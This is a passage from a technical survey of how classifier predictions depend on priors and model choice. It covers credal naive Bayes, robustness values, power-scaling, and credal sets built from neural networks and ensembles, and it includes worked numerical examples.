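Each comparison can also stop early, once it is clear whether A's smallest lead over B is positive. Nakharutai and colleagues tested these improvements on randomly generated problems with up to 256 options, and their sorted method was the fastest throughout. The sorted method was no faster in these tests when interval dominance was used first to remove the weakest options with little computation, as Troffaes had suggested.

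### The naive credal classifier

The naive credal classifier is naive Bayes with a set of priors instead of one. In *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, Zaffalon (2001) derived an exact procedure for it that requires an amount of computation linear in the number of features. The following version is from *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008).

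Training consists of counting. Among N training cases, let n(c) be the number in class c, and let n(aⱼ, c) be the number in class c that share the new case's value aⱼ for feature j.

The priors then add s hidden observations, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. A share t(c) of them belongs to class c, and a share t(aⱼ, c) belongs to class c and also has the value aⱼ. For each feature, the shares of its possible values within a class add up to t(c). All shares must be above 0. A prior of this kind gives the estimates

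P(c) = [n(c) + s·t(c)] / (N + s)

P(aⱼ | c) = [n(aⱼ, c) + s·t(aⱼ, c)] / [n(c) + s·t(c)]

To test whether A dominates B, the classifier looks for the prior that is worst for A. Most of that prior is easy to work out when there are at least two features. Hidden members of A should have none of the new case's feature values, hidden members of B should have all of them, and the other classes should get no hidden observations. (The shares cannot be exactly 0, but they can come as close to it as we like.)

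All that remains is to divide the hidden observations between A and B. If B gets a share t and there are k features, the ratio of A's posterior probability to B's is

h(t) = [(n(B) + st) / (n(A) + s − st)]^(k−1) × Π n(aⱼ, A) / [n(aⱼ, B) + st]

where Π means multiplying over the features. A dominates B if h stays above 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. Corani and Zaffalon prove that, when no count n(aⱼ, A) is zero, h is convex. It therefore has no separate dips where a numerical search could get stuck. If one of those counts is zero, h is zero, and the analyst has to trim the extreme priors first.

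The classifier repeats the test for every pair of classes, in both directions.

Suppose the training data contain 10 members of A and 10 of B, and s is 1. The new case has two features. Six members of A and four of B share its value for the first feature, and five members of each class share its value for the second. Without the hidden observation, the odds are (6 × 5) / (4 × 5), or 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. With it, h falls from 1.36 at t = 0 to 1.10 at t = 1. Because h stays above 1, A is more probable than B under every prior, and the case is stable.

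A simpler version of the test bounds each probability separately. Willot, Destercke and Belahcène (2023), in *Prime Implicants as a Versatile Tool to Explain Robust Classification*, multiply the lowest ratio of the class frequencies by a lower probability over an upper one for each feature:

min [P(A) / P(B)] × Π [lower P(aⱼ | A) / upper P(aⱼ | B)]

The bounds come from the imprecise Dirichlet model. In the example, the result is (10/11) × (6/11 × 5/11) / (5/11 × 6/11), or 0.91, so A no longer dominates B and the system abstains.

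Both versions use s = 1 but allow different priors. In Corani and Zaffalon's set, the same hidden observations make B more common and change the feature probabilities within B, and moving them to B leaves fewer to lower the feature probabilities within A. The simpler version chooses the worst value for each probability independently, as if each had its own hidden observation. Its set of priors is therefore larger and it abstains more often, so an analyst who reports s should also report which version they used.

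The number of features also matters, because a hidden observation can count against A once for each feature. Suppose again that each class has 10 members and that, for each feature, five members of B have the new case's value. For A to dominate B, the odds without the hidden observation must be above about 1.3 to 1 with two features and about 2.6 to 1 with ten. If all the counts are ten times as large, odds of about 1.1 to 1 are enough with ten features.

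In the ten-feature case with small counts, the worst prior for A assigns about 83% of the hidden observation to B. Checking only t = 0 and t = 1 would miss this prior, though the resulting error would be tiny here.

Willot and colleagues applied the classifier to 101 animals in seven classes. They left out two features, hair and milk, that would have made the task too easy, and ran the classifier with s set to 0.5, 1 and 2. It classified the giraffe as a mammal each time. It classified the seal as a mammal at 0.5, but returned mammal, reptile, fish and amphibian at 1 and 2. This is understandable, since a seal breathes with lungs and lays no eggs but has fins and no legs.

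A stable answer can still be wrong, as with the tortoise, which the classifier called a mammal at both 0.5 and 1. At 2, it returned every class except fish. The training data contained only four reptiles, most of them snake-like, so a large four-legged animal looked more like a mammal.

Corani and Zaffalon also extend the test to missing data. If nobody knows why some values are missing, the classifier can consider every way of filling them in. When it tests A against B, the worst case for A is that missing values in members of A never match the new case and those in members of B always do. The classifier therefore lowers the counts for A, raises those for B and minimises the same function. Values missing from the new case itself need some extra work.

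The classifier returns a single class much less often when it does not assume that values are missing at random. Corani and Zaffalon removed 5% of the feature values at random from 18 data sets. With the assumption, the classifier returned a single class for 91% of cases on average, and without it, for 33%. Most of the abstentions in the second run therefore came from uncertainty about the missing values rather than the choice of prior. The list of classes alone does not show which of the two caused an abstention, but running the classifier both ways would.

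### Averaging over models with a minimum weight

Corani and Antonucci test dominance for their set of priors over k models as follows. Let wⱼ be the prior weight of model mⱼ, and let Lⱼ measure how well that model predicted the training data. Then define

γⱼ = P(A | x, mⱼ) × Lⱼ and δⱼ = P(B | x, mⱼ) × Lⱼ

A dominates B if the smallest possible value of

Σ γⱼwⱼ / Σ δⱼwⱼ

is above 1, where each wⱼ is at least the minimum weight ε and the weights sum to 1.

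The top and the bottom of this fraction are both linear in the weights, but the fraction itself is not, so it isn't yet a linear programme. A change of variables named after Charnes and Cooper turns it into one. Let t = 1 / Σ δⱼwⱼ (a scaling factor here, not a share of hidden observations) and let yⱼ = t × wⱼ. Multiplying the top and bottom by t leaves the fraction unchanged and makes the bottom equal to 1. The problem becomes

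minimise Σ γⱼyⱼ, subject to Σ δⱼyⱼ = 1, Σ yⱼ = t and yⱼ ≥ εt for every j

The problem is now linear. Once the software has solved it, dividing each yⱼ by t gives the prior weights that are worst for A.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two models. The first model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. The first model's prior weight can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Whether every weight in this range gives the same class depends on the likelihood ratio L₁/L₂, which measures how well the first model predicted the training data relative to the second.

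| Likelihood ratio | Posterior weight of the first model | Posterior probability of A | Smallest ratio of A to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.95 | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.64 | Prior-dependent |
| 20 | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 1.82 | Stable, A |

With a likelihood ratio of 2, we can set L₁ to 2 and L₂ to 1, so γ is (1.6, 0.3) and δ is (0.4, 0.7). The linear programme reaches its minimum ratio of 0.64 at y₁ = 0.149, y₂ = 1.343 and t = 1.493. Dividing y₁ by t gives a prior weight of 0.1 for the first model, the lowest the set allows.

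The classification is A when the first model has more than 40% of the posterior weight. With a likelihood ratio of 2, this requires a prior weight above 0.25. That threshold is inside the range, so the class depends on the prior. Once the likelihood ratio exceeds 6, even a prior weight of 0.1 is enough, and the class no longer depends on the prior.

Testing only whether A dominates B doesn't require the fraction. A beats B whenever Σ (γⱼ − δⱼ)wⱼ is positive, and this sum is already linear in the weights. It is smallest when every model gets the minimum weight and the rest goes to the model with the lowest γⱼ − δⱼ. In the example, the smallest value is −0.24 with a likelihood ratio of 2 and 0.84 with a ratio of 20. The calculation takes one pass over the models and needs no solver. A linear programme is more useful when the set has other constraints, such as an expert's view that one model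 is at least as plausible as two others together.

The system can skip the test whenever all the models favour A over B, because A then beats B whatever the weights are.

Corani and Antonucci estimate that with l classes and k models, the time to classify a case grows as l²k³ for their credal classifier and as lk² for an ordinary average. The extra factor of l comes from comparing the classes in pairs, and the extra factor of k from solving a linear programme for each pair. To save time, they drop any model whose likelihood is less than a ten-thousandth of the best model's. This has little effect on the test because, with ten models and ε = 0.01, the most favourable prior gives a dropped model 91 times the weight of the best one, so its posterior weight would still be less than 1% of the best model's. On average over their 40 data sets, ordinary averaging was right on 83% of the stable cases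 and 52% of the prior-dependent ones.

Other ways of setting weights do not lead to a linear programme. When Corani and Antonucci smooth the models' weights logarithmically, the fraction contains logarithms of the prior weights, and they minimise it with a general numerical method. In the marmot study, the problem is easier if the covariates share one prior chance of inclusion, because only one number varies. Corani and Mignatti then find the lower and upper probabilities analytically. The worst value can lie anywhere in the range, so checking only the ends of the range, 0.05 and 0.95, is not enough.

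If each covariate has its own chance, there are six numbers to vary. Corani and Mignatti use a local solver, which improves a starting guess step by step. The solver could stop at a value that isn't the true minimum, which would make a prior-dependent case look stable.

We can get an exact answer here too. If we hold five of the chances fixed, the posterior probability of a class is a ratio of two linear functions of the sixth, so it either only rises or only falls as the sixth increases. Its lowest and highest values therefore occur when every chance is at one end of its range. Six covariates give 2⁶ = 64 such combinations to check, and each further covariate doubles the number.

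## Measuring how far the model can shift before the prediction changes

A test with a fixed set of priors shows only whether the prediction changes within that set, and the result can depend on how wide the analyst made the set, as it did with the choice of s in the 6-to-4 sample. An analyst who doesn't want to commit to a width can start with a very small set and enlarge it until the prediction changes. The size at which this happens is the robustness value of the case. The system can then abstain on the cases with the lowest values.

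In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) define a robustness value for the predictions of generative classifiers, which learn a joint distribution p(c, x) of classes and features and predict the class c that makes p(c, x) largest for the given features x. They surround p with a neighbourhood of other distributions, whose size depends on a parameter ε. At ε = 0 the neighbourhood contains only p, and each larger neighbourhood includes the smaller ones. The robustness value is the smallest ε at which some distribution in the neighbourhood predicts another class or produces a tie.

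The neighbourhood surrounds the whole learned distribution, which depends on more than the prior. The distribution can also be wrong because the training set was small, the features are not really independent, or the new cases come from a different population. A low robustness value means that a small error from any source could change the prediction, so it does not show that the prediction is sensitive to the prior in particular.

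The value also does not estimate the size of the error. Detavernier and De Bock regard this as an advantage, because measuring how far new cases differ from the training data requires labelled examples of the new cases.

### Contaminating the joint distribution

The simplest neighbourhood of p contains every distribution made by mixing p with a share ε of any other distribution q over classes and features. This is the same kind of contamination as for a reference prior.

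Let A be the predicted class for a case with features x, and B the runner-up. The worst q for A puts all its probability on one combination, class B with features x. A's joint probability falls to (1 − ε) p(A, x), while B's becomes (1 − ε) p(B, x) + ε. If D is the difference p(A, x) − p(B, x), the two classes tie when

(1 − ε) D = ε, which gives ε = D / (1 + D)

D cannot exceed 1, so this "global" robustness value cannot exceed 1/2.

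Suppose the joint probabilities are 0.012 for A and 0.004 for B. Their difference, D, is 0.008, and the robustness value is 0.008/1.008, or 0.0079. At that level of contamination, both joint probabilities are 0.0119.

If A and B are the only classes, A's posterior probability is 0.75. Contamination of less than 1% can still overturn the prediction, because q can concentrate on a combination of features that has a probability of only 0.016 under p. Contaminating only the class frequencies has much less effect. If both classes have a prior of 0.5, the prior for A has to fall to 0.25 before B's posterior probability equals A's, which takes an ε of 0.5. A robustness value therefore means little unless the analyst also reports what the contamination applies to.

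The global value also depends on how common the features are, because D equals p(x) times the difference between the two posterior probabilities. A case with joint probabilities of 0.12 and 0.04 has the same posterior as the first case, but its robustness value is 0.074, about nine times as high. Unusual cases get low values even if their evidence is clear.

### Contaminating each part of naive Bayes

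Detavernier and De Bock also define a "local" value for naive Bayes, in which every member of the neighbourhood is itself a naive Bayes classifier. They contaminate the class frequencies and each feature's distribution within each class separately, all with the same ε. In the worst case for A, every contamination lowers a probability that A relies on or raises one that B relies on. The classes tie when

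[p(B) + u] × Π [p(aⱼ | B) + u] = p(A, x), where u = ε / (1 − ε)

The left side increases with ε, so bisection can find the solution. If there are several rival classes, the value is the smallest ε at which any of them ties with the predicted class.

With two features and a prior of 0.5 for each class, the earlier joint probabilities of 0.012 and 0.004 can give different local robustness values. If the new case's feature values have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.1 in class B, the local value is 0.054. If they have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01, it is only 0.018. The global value is 0.0079 in both cases. In the second case, B has the lower joint probability almost entirely because of one very small probability, and raising that estimate slightly would change the prediction.

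The imprecise Dirichlet model is also a contamination of this kind. With n observations, it mixes the observed frequencies with a share s/(n + s) of some other distribution, so it allows more error in an estimate from 5 observations than in one from 500. The local robustness value applies the same ε to both estimates. Two cases can therefore have equal robustness values even though the estimates used to classify one are much less certain.

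### Forests, and classifiers without a joint distribution

A generative forest is a random forest, an average of many decision trees, in which each tree defines a joint distribution of classes and features. Each branching point in a tree takes a weighted average of the distributions below it, using learned weights. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) varies these weights. It keeps the distributions at the ends of the branches fixed and the trees equally weighted, so the class frequencies change only indirectly.

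To test a neighbourhood of a given size, the method computes A's lead over B in joint probability at the end of each branch. It then works up the tree, choosing the weights at each branching point that make the average lead smallest, and averages the results over the trees. The prediction is stable if this average is positive for every rival class. The method repeats the test with other sizes to find the size at which the lead reaches zero.

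The same paper allows neighbourhoods other than contamination, for forests and for naive Bayes. For a neighbourhood of size δ, a single probability q can take these values, within the limits of 0 and 1:

- Contamination: from (1 − δ)q to (1 − δ)q + δ
- Total variation: from q − δ to q + δ
- Chi-squared: from q − √(δq(1 − q)) to q + √(δq(1 − q))

How the shift is measured matters most for small probabilities. Under total variation, a δ of 0.01 can reduce a probability of 0.01 to zero. In naive Bayes that makes the whole product zero, so a single feature value that is rare in the predicted class keeps the robustness value low.

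Many popular classifiers, such as gradient boosting, estimate only the posterior P(c | x) and have no joint distribution to contaminate. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, found a neighbourhood that works for them. It contains the distributions that roughly preserve the odds between any two events. For B to catch up with A, a distribution must change the odds between them by a factor of P(A | x) / P(B | x), and some distribution in a neighbourhood of that size does so. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robustness value is

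[P(A | x) − P(B | x)] / P(A | x)

For posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25, this is 0.67, however rare the features are. The formula also works for continuous features such as weight. Global contamination usually gives zero for these features, because any exact combination of measurements has probability zero.

With two classes, however, the formula reduces to 2 − 1/P(A | x), which ranks cases in the same order as the posterior probability and so adds no information to it. An overconfident classifier will also get high robustness values, so Lassance and De Bock recommend correcting overconfidence before computing them.

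### How well robustness values rank errors

Detavernier and De Bock first tested the idea on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes on 25, 50 or 100 cases drawn from a distribution that either matched that of the test data or differed from it by a controlled amount. They used 100 training sets for each of the nine combinations of sample size and distribution, and compared the global and local values with five uncertainty scores, including the probability of the predicted class.

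With 100 training cases and no shift, the robustness values ranked the errors about as well as the uncertainty scores did. As the training sets got smaller and the shift larger, the uncertainty scores became much worse at this. The robustness values still ranked the errors well except with 25 cases and the largest shift, and even there they did better than the uncertainty scores. They also varied less from one training set to another.

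The results on real data are more mixed. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, ran naive Bayes on 14 public data sets and compared the local robustness value with entropy, which measures how evenly the posterior is spread over the classes. They used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy on the answered cases over all rejection rates. The local robustness value had the larger area on six data sets and entropy had the larger area on eight.

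*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) later reported a larger comparison, which included six uncertainty scores and used generative forests as well as naive Bayes. Three of the scores come from ten classifiers trained on resampled data. In one part of the experiment, the researchers trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and replaced 20% of the feature values with wrong ones. The table gives areas averaged over the 14 data sets.

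| Classifier and training data | Local robustness | Global robustness | Probability of predicted class | Best uncertainty score | Data sets where local robustness was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 6 |
| Generative forest, standard | 0.896 | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 7 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases with 20% noise | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 9 |

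Local robustness looks better by number of wins than by average. With naive Bayes and standard training data, it won on more data sets than any other score but had a lower average than the plain probability of the predicted class, because it lost by wider margins. It has the highest average in the other two rows, though its lead over the best uncertainty score is only about 0.01.

Global robustness did worst on SPECT Heart, a data set with 22 features, where its area was 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the best score. A likely reason is its dependence on p(x). With so many features, some combinations are many times rarer than others, so the ranking may mostly reflect how common a case is.

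A later experiment compared the three kinds of neighbourhood on 11 data sets. For naive Bayes, chi-squared had the largest average area, 0.884, against 0.882 for the best uncertainty score. For forests, total variation had the largest, 0.880 against 0.877. These gaps are too small to pick a winner, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to do so. The ranking also changed with the rejection rate. When the forests rejected 90% of cases, the best uncertainty score reached 91.7% accuracy, against 90.5% for total variation.

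The forests' probabilities were a poor guide to which cases to reject. Accuracy fell from 83.8% after rejecting the 10% of cases with the lowest probabilities to 81.4% after rejecting 90%, so the predictions with the highest probabilities were less accurate than the rest. Robustness values avoided this problem without retraining, whereas the best uncertainty scores required ten extra classifiers.

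### Combining robustness with uncertainty

A case can have a confident posterior and a low robustness value, or the reverse, so each score might catch errors that the other misses. Detavernier and De Bock rank the cases by each score and take a weighted average of the two positions:

γ × position by uncertainty + (1 − γ) × position by robustness

They choose the weight γ that gives the largest area on the training data.

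On a breast cancer data set, the area was 0.9968 for entropy, 0.9961 for global robustness and 0.9978 for the combination. The combination's gain is small when averaged over all rejection rates, but at a rejection rate of 10%, the combination made fewer than half as many errors as entropy alone.

On eight of the 14 data sets, combining entropy with global robustness worked better than using either measure alone. Combining entropy with local robustness did so on only four, and it tied with entropy alone on four more. On a survey of older people's health, both combinations did worse than each of the measures they combined.

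Choosing the weight is difficult. Detavernier and De Bock later added cross-validation, which tests each candidate weight on held-back training data, to reduce overfitting. For forests with local robustness, the procedure still chose a weight of exactly 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 data sets, so it used only one of the scores. On one data set of school results, with naive Bayes, it put all the weight on uncertainty, although putting almost all of it on robustness would have worked best on the test data.

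Robustness values can also help a system choose between classifiers. On 15 data sets, Lassance and De Bock let the system switch from the most accurate classifier to the second most accurate when the second one's prediction was sufficiently more robust. The better of their two rules for setting the threshold beat the single best classifier on 11 data sets, though always by less than 0.2 percentage points. After they corrupted 5% of the training and validation labels, it beat the single best classifier on 12, and none of four existing methods did so on more than seven.

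### Changing only the prior

To isolate the effect of the prior, an analyst has to vary it while keeping the likelihood fixed. Power-scaling does this by raising the prior density to a power α, which strengthens the prior when α is above 1 and weakens it when α is below 1. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this without refitting the model.

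Software for Bayesian models usually represents a posterior by thousands of sampled parameter values. To see the posterior under a scaled prior, the method keeps the samples and gives each sampled value θ the weight

w(θ) = prior(θ)^(α − 1)

The likelihood does not appear in the weight because it is the same before and after scaling. The analyst can then recompute any quantity, including the probability of a class for a new case, as a weighted average. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the average is unreliable, and the software warns the user.

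Suppose a system predicts whether the next trial will succeed. Its prior for the success rate is Beta(3, 9), equivalent to 3 hidden successes and 9 hidden failures. The data are 6 successes in 10 trials. Raising a Beta(a, b) density to the power α gives Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1), so we can check the results exactly.

| Power | Scaled prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
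| 2 | Beta(5, 17) | Beta(11, 21) | 0.34 | Failure |
| 1 | Beta(3, 9) | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 | Failure |
| 0.5 | Beta(2, 5) | Beta(8, 9) | 0.47 | Failure |
| 0.1 | Beta(1.2, 1.8) | Beta(7.2, 5.8) | 0.55 | Success |

Raising the prior to a power of 0.5 gives a sampled success rate of 0.6 3.4 times the weight of a rate of 0.4, because the original prior made the higher rate much less probable. The prediction changes at a power of 1/3. This threshold is like a robustness value, but it measures sensitivity only to the prior.

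Kallioinen and colleagues recommend staying close to a power of 1, where reweighting is reliable. Their plots typically run from 0.8 to 1.25. Over that range, the posterior mean in the example moves only from 0.43 to 0.39, so the analyst would not see the reversal. Their numerical check changes the power by just 1% and measures how fast the posterior shifts. It would probably give a warning here, since the posterior mean moves by about 0.6 standard deviations per doubling of the power and the warning threshold corresponds to about 0.3. The warning would show that the prior matters, but not that a weaker prior changes the prediction.

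The check can also miss changes in other quantities. In a model of 220 tests for bacteria in children with ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children vary. The check flagged the parameter with that prior but not the treatment effects, although their estimates differed from those under more reasonable priors.

A prediction can be stable even when the model's parameters are sensitive to the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit, and all six coefficients depended on the prior. The measurements separate the two kinds of note perfectly, so many different sets of coefficients can classify the notes correctly, and the data put little limit on how large the coefficients can be. For a classifier, it therefore makes more sense to reweight the class probabilities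 of each case than to check the coefficients.

Power-scaling also changes a prior in only one way. It cannot move the prior's centre without changing its shape. It also leaves a uniform prior unchanged, so an analyst who starts with one will never get a warning, even if other reasonable priors would change the answer.

### Training one network for many priors

Reaching a power of 0.1 in a complex model normally requires refitting it, and a thorough search may need hundreds of fits. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to replace those fits. The method chooses a prior at random, simulates parameters and data under it, and repeats this thousands of times. The network takes the data and the prior's setting as inputs and learns to output the posterior. After training, changing the prior only requires changing an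 input.

In a model of a COVID-19 outbreak, training one shared network with 16,384 simulations and evaluating 1,000 priors took 26 minutes. Elsemüller and colleagues estimate that training a separate network for each prior would take 5,557 minutes, or almost four days. The shared network was slightly less accurate under the original prior, with an average error of 5.53 against 5.42.

The method can also handle much larger changes than reweighting can. Elsemüller and colleagues used it to compare four models of how people make quick decisions, raising the prior to powers from 0.1 to 10. They combined 81 settings of the prior with 100 resampled versions of the data and 20 separately trained networks, which gave 162,000 sets of posterior model probabilities. The most probable model changed under some settings of the prior.

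All 20 networks were almost perfect on simulated data, but on the real data they disagreed far more than the results varied with the prior. The real data was unlike anything in the simulations, so the networks were extrapolating. With a single network, an analyst could not have told whether a change in the answer came from the prior or from the network's error. The analyst also has to decide which priors to include before training, because the network has no basis for answering under a kind of prior missing from the simulations.

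## Testing neural networks and language models

The tests described so far require a prior that the analyst can write down and change. A neural network also learns under a prior, but most of it is implicit in the network's design and training. Several methods now produce a set of predictions from networks, which researchers usually also call a credal set. Most of these methods vary something other than the prior, so disagreement within the set does not show that the classification depends on the prior.

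### Where a network's prior sits

A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logits depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. A Bayesian neural network has an explicit prior on each weight, usually a normal distribution centered at zero, and averages its predictions over the posterior.

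An ordinary network has a similar prior if its training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training then minimises

average loss + (λ/2) × Σ w²

where the loss for a case is −log of the probability given to its true class. With N training cases, the best weights are the same as the most probable weights under a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(Nλ). Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, present a software package and a large benchmark of uncertainty methods. For one part of it they trained an 18-layer image network on 45,000 pictures with λ = 0.0005, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.21.

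The architecture is also part of the prior. A network cannot learn a function it cannot represent, however much data it sees, just as a model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Initialisation matters because many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the random starting point influences which of them training finds. Pretraining, or training on other data beforehand, can supply the prior directly. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the benchmark includes a Bayesian neural network whose prior is centred on the weights of an already trained network.

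TabPFN is a network for tabular data that its developers trained on many synthetic data sets. The user gives it the training cases together with the new case, and it returns a prediction without changing its weights. Its prior is the distribution of those synthetic data sets, so the program that generated them determines the prior.

None of this gives the analyst a list of priors to try. Few people have an opinion about whether a weight's standard deviation should be 0.2 or 2, and in many networks the question hardly makes sense, because later layers rescale the outputs and cancel a change in the size of the weights. Changing the architecture or the pretraining data requires retraining and changes more than the prior. A random seed doesn't express anybody's belief. TabPFN would need new synthetic data and a new network for a new prior because, unlike Elsemüller and colleagues' network, it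 doesn't take the prior as an input.

Class frequencies are the exception. A network learns them from its training data, and an analyst can replace them afterwards by adjusting each logit:

new logit = old logit + log(new frequency / old frequency)

Suppose 20% of the training cases belonged to class A, and the network gives a new case a probability of 0.43 for A. If A makes up 40% of the new population, the adjustment raises the probability to 0.67, as in the first worked example. This takes no retraining, but it relies on the network's probabilities being accurate and on class frequency being the only difference between the two populations.

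### Running a Bayesian network under several priors

The most direct test is to train one Bayesian network per prior and compare the results. The benchmark's version, the credal Bayesian neural network, uses ten priors that differ only in standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the standard deviations run from 0.1 to 3.0. In an ordinary network, that would be like varying the weight decay by a factor of 900.

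Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for networks of this size, so each training run finds an approximate one. The method draws 20 sets of weights from each posterior and averages their predictions, which gives ten probability distributions for every new case. The credal set contains these ten distributions and all their weighted averages. To choose a single class, the method takes the one whose lowest probability across the ten distributions is highest.

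Hofman and colleagues had to choose the ten standard deviations because the paper that introduced the method did not list its priors and its code repository was empty. The range is wide, but it doesn't represent anyone's knowledge about the pictures.

This method comes closest of those in this section to testing prior-dependence, but part of the spread may come from the approximation and the sampling. If a class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws of the weights, an average over 20 draws has a standard error of 0.045, and two such averages can easily differ by 0.06 even when the posteriors are identical. The benchmark lacks a control that trains ten networks under the same prior with different seeds to show how much spread to expect from chance.

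The amount of computation grows with the number of priors, and grows faster if the analyst also doubts the likelihood. In *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023) note that the original procedure applies Bayes' rule to every combination of an extreme prior and an extreme likelihood. With ten priors and five likelihoods, it would have to compute 50 posteriors.

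Their theorem replaces the combinations with a single bound. For two classes, A and B, the upper probability of A is

(upper prior of A × upper likelihood of A) / (the same product + lower prior of B × lower likelihood of B)

Suppose the prior for A is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the features have a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B. The upper probability of A is then 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73. The same formula gives B an upper probability of about 0.67, so A's lower probability is about 0.33. Caprio and colleagues planned to use the theorem to reduce the computation that Bayesian neural networks with several priors need. This is harder than the example suggests, because each product becomes an integral over all the network's weights.

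### Sets from ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the training data. The benchmark uses ten networks per ensemble. When it starts from a pretrained network, the members share the same starting weights and differ only in data order. Ensembles are usually used by averaging their members' probabilities.

There are two common ways to turn the members' predictions into a set of distributions. One takes their convex hull, which contains the predictions and all their weighted averages. The other finds each class's lowest and highest probability among the members and includes every distribution within those intervals. The interval method then gets a single distribution by moving every class the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper probability, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities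 sum to 1.

The intervals don't preserve which probabilities occurred together so, as with interval dominance, they can include a distribution in which B wins even though A wins for every distribution in the hull.

Convex hulls are easy to score. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* defines the total uncertainty of a set by how far its worst member is from certainty about a single class. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, this equals one minus the highest lower probability of any class. If the score is below 1/2, one class has more than half the probability under every member, so every member predicts that class. With two classes, the converse also holds, apart from ties. A separate score for the spread alone is half the largest distance between any two members, which takes 45 comparisons for ten members. For example, if two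 members predict (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and (0.38, 0.32, 0.30), total uncertainty is 0.62 and the spread score is 0.11.

All the members learn under the same prior, so their disagreements come from the randomness of training. Researchers often treat the members as samples from one posterior, but this doesn't make the hull a set of posteriors. Suppose half of the samples give A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3. The posterior probability of A is the average, 0.6. A different prior might shift the balance to 55% and 45%, which gives 0.63. The classification is A under both priors, but the hull runs from 0.3 to 0.9 and makes the case look unstable. The hull can also make an unstable case look stable, because ten networks that share a prior may agree on a class that another reasonable prior would change. An ensemble can also miss a disagreement because it has too few members.

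### Sets of models that fit almost as well

A third approach keeps every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least a fraction α of the highest likelihood any model achieves. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) call this criterion "prior-free" in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* and consider that an advantage, since people can disagree about which priors to include in a set.

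Searching all such models is impossible for neural networks, so the usual method trains ten networks and stops training each one when its fit reaches a chosen level. Each network starts with a strong bias towards a different class so that the networks differ. Because training stops early, this takes somewhat less computation than an ordinary ensemble.

The benchmark used this method with α = 1, so every member had to fit as well as the reference model. The differences between members then come from the starting biases and the randomness of training. A lower α would also admit models that fit worse. The analyst doesn't vary a prior in either case, although a model that fits almost as well as the best one might rank first under some other prior.

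Hofman and colleagues also checked how often these sets contain the true class probabilities, which they estimated from several people's votes on each image. On microscope images of mouse bone, with three classes, the convex hull contained the estimated probabilities for only 3% of the images, and the class-by-class intervals did little better. On a small set of magnetic resonance images with two classes, the hull contained them for 27%. The sets of well-fitting models contained them for 83% of those images, but their intervals were 0.67 wide on average, which gives little information when there are only two classes.

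Part of the shortfall is probably noise in the votes, because the mouse bone images had about 15 votes each and a proportion out of 15 is a rough estimate. Still, 3% is low enough to suggest that ten networks trained on the same data are far too similar for their hull to represent what is unknown.

### Deriving intervals from one trained network

Decalibration needs no further training. It uses the logits of a single network and asks how far the probability of each class could move before the network fits its training data noticeably worse. For each class, the procedure is:

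1. Add the same number t to that class's logit in every training case.
2. Find the lowest and highest t at which the likelihood is still at least α times its original value.
3. Add each of these two numbers to the class's logit in the new case. The results are the class's lower and upper probabilities.

Hofman and colleagues prove that the acceptable values of t form a single interval, so a simple search can find each end. Ten classes need 20 searches, and their results can be reused for all new cases. Shifting all the logits at once would explore more possibilities, but it would make finding the lower probabilities a hard problem with many possible solutions.

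Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Half of 100 training cases belong to A, and a network gave each of the 100 a probability of 0.5 for A. With α = 0.5, A's logit can move by 0.236 in either direction, so a new case with a probability of 0.600 for A gets an interval from 0.542 to 0.655. With 1,000 such training cases, the interval is only 0.582 to 0.618.

Adding t to a class's logit has the same form as changing the class's frequency. In the example with 100 cases, a shift of 0.236 multiplies the odds of A by 1.27, as would raising the prior for A from 0.50 to 0.56. Decalibration therefore resembles a test of the prior on class frequencies, except that the training data determine the range instead of what an analyst considers reasonable. It doesn't test the prior on the weights, the architecture or the pretraining data.

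With two classes, the method adds no information about which cases are doubtful, because a threshold on the ordinary score would find the same ones. When only the class frequencies change, the doubtful cases are always those that score between two fixed cut-offs, here 0.44 and 0.56.

The method is useful because it works on networks that only their developers could retrain. Hofman and colleagues applied it to TabPFN, a "prior-fitted" network, and to CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions. CLIP misclassified one picture of a ship standing out of the water in a dock. The intervals for that picture were wide for all ten classes and highest for ship, truck and automobile, so the true class remained plausible. With TabPFN, using the method to choose which cases to label next improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. But the method shifted TabPFN's outputs, not its synthetic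 training tasks, so it did not test the network's prior.

### How well the sets identify errors

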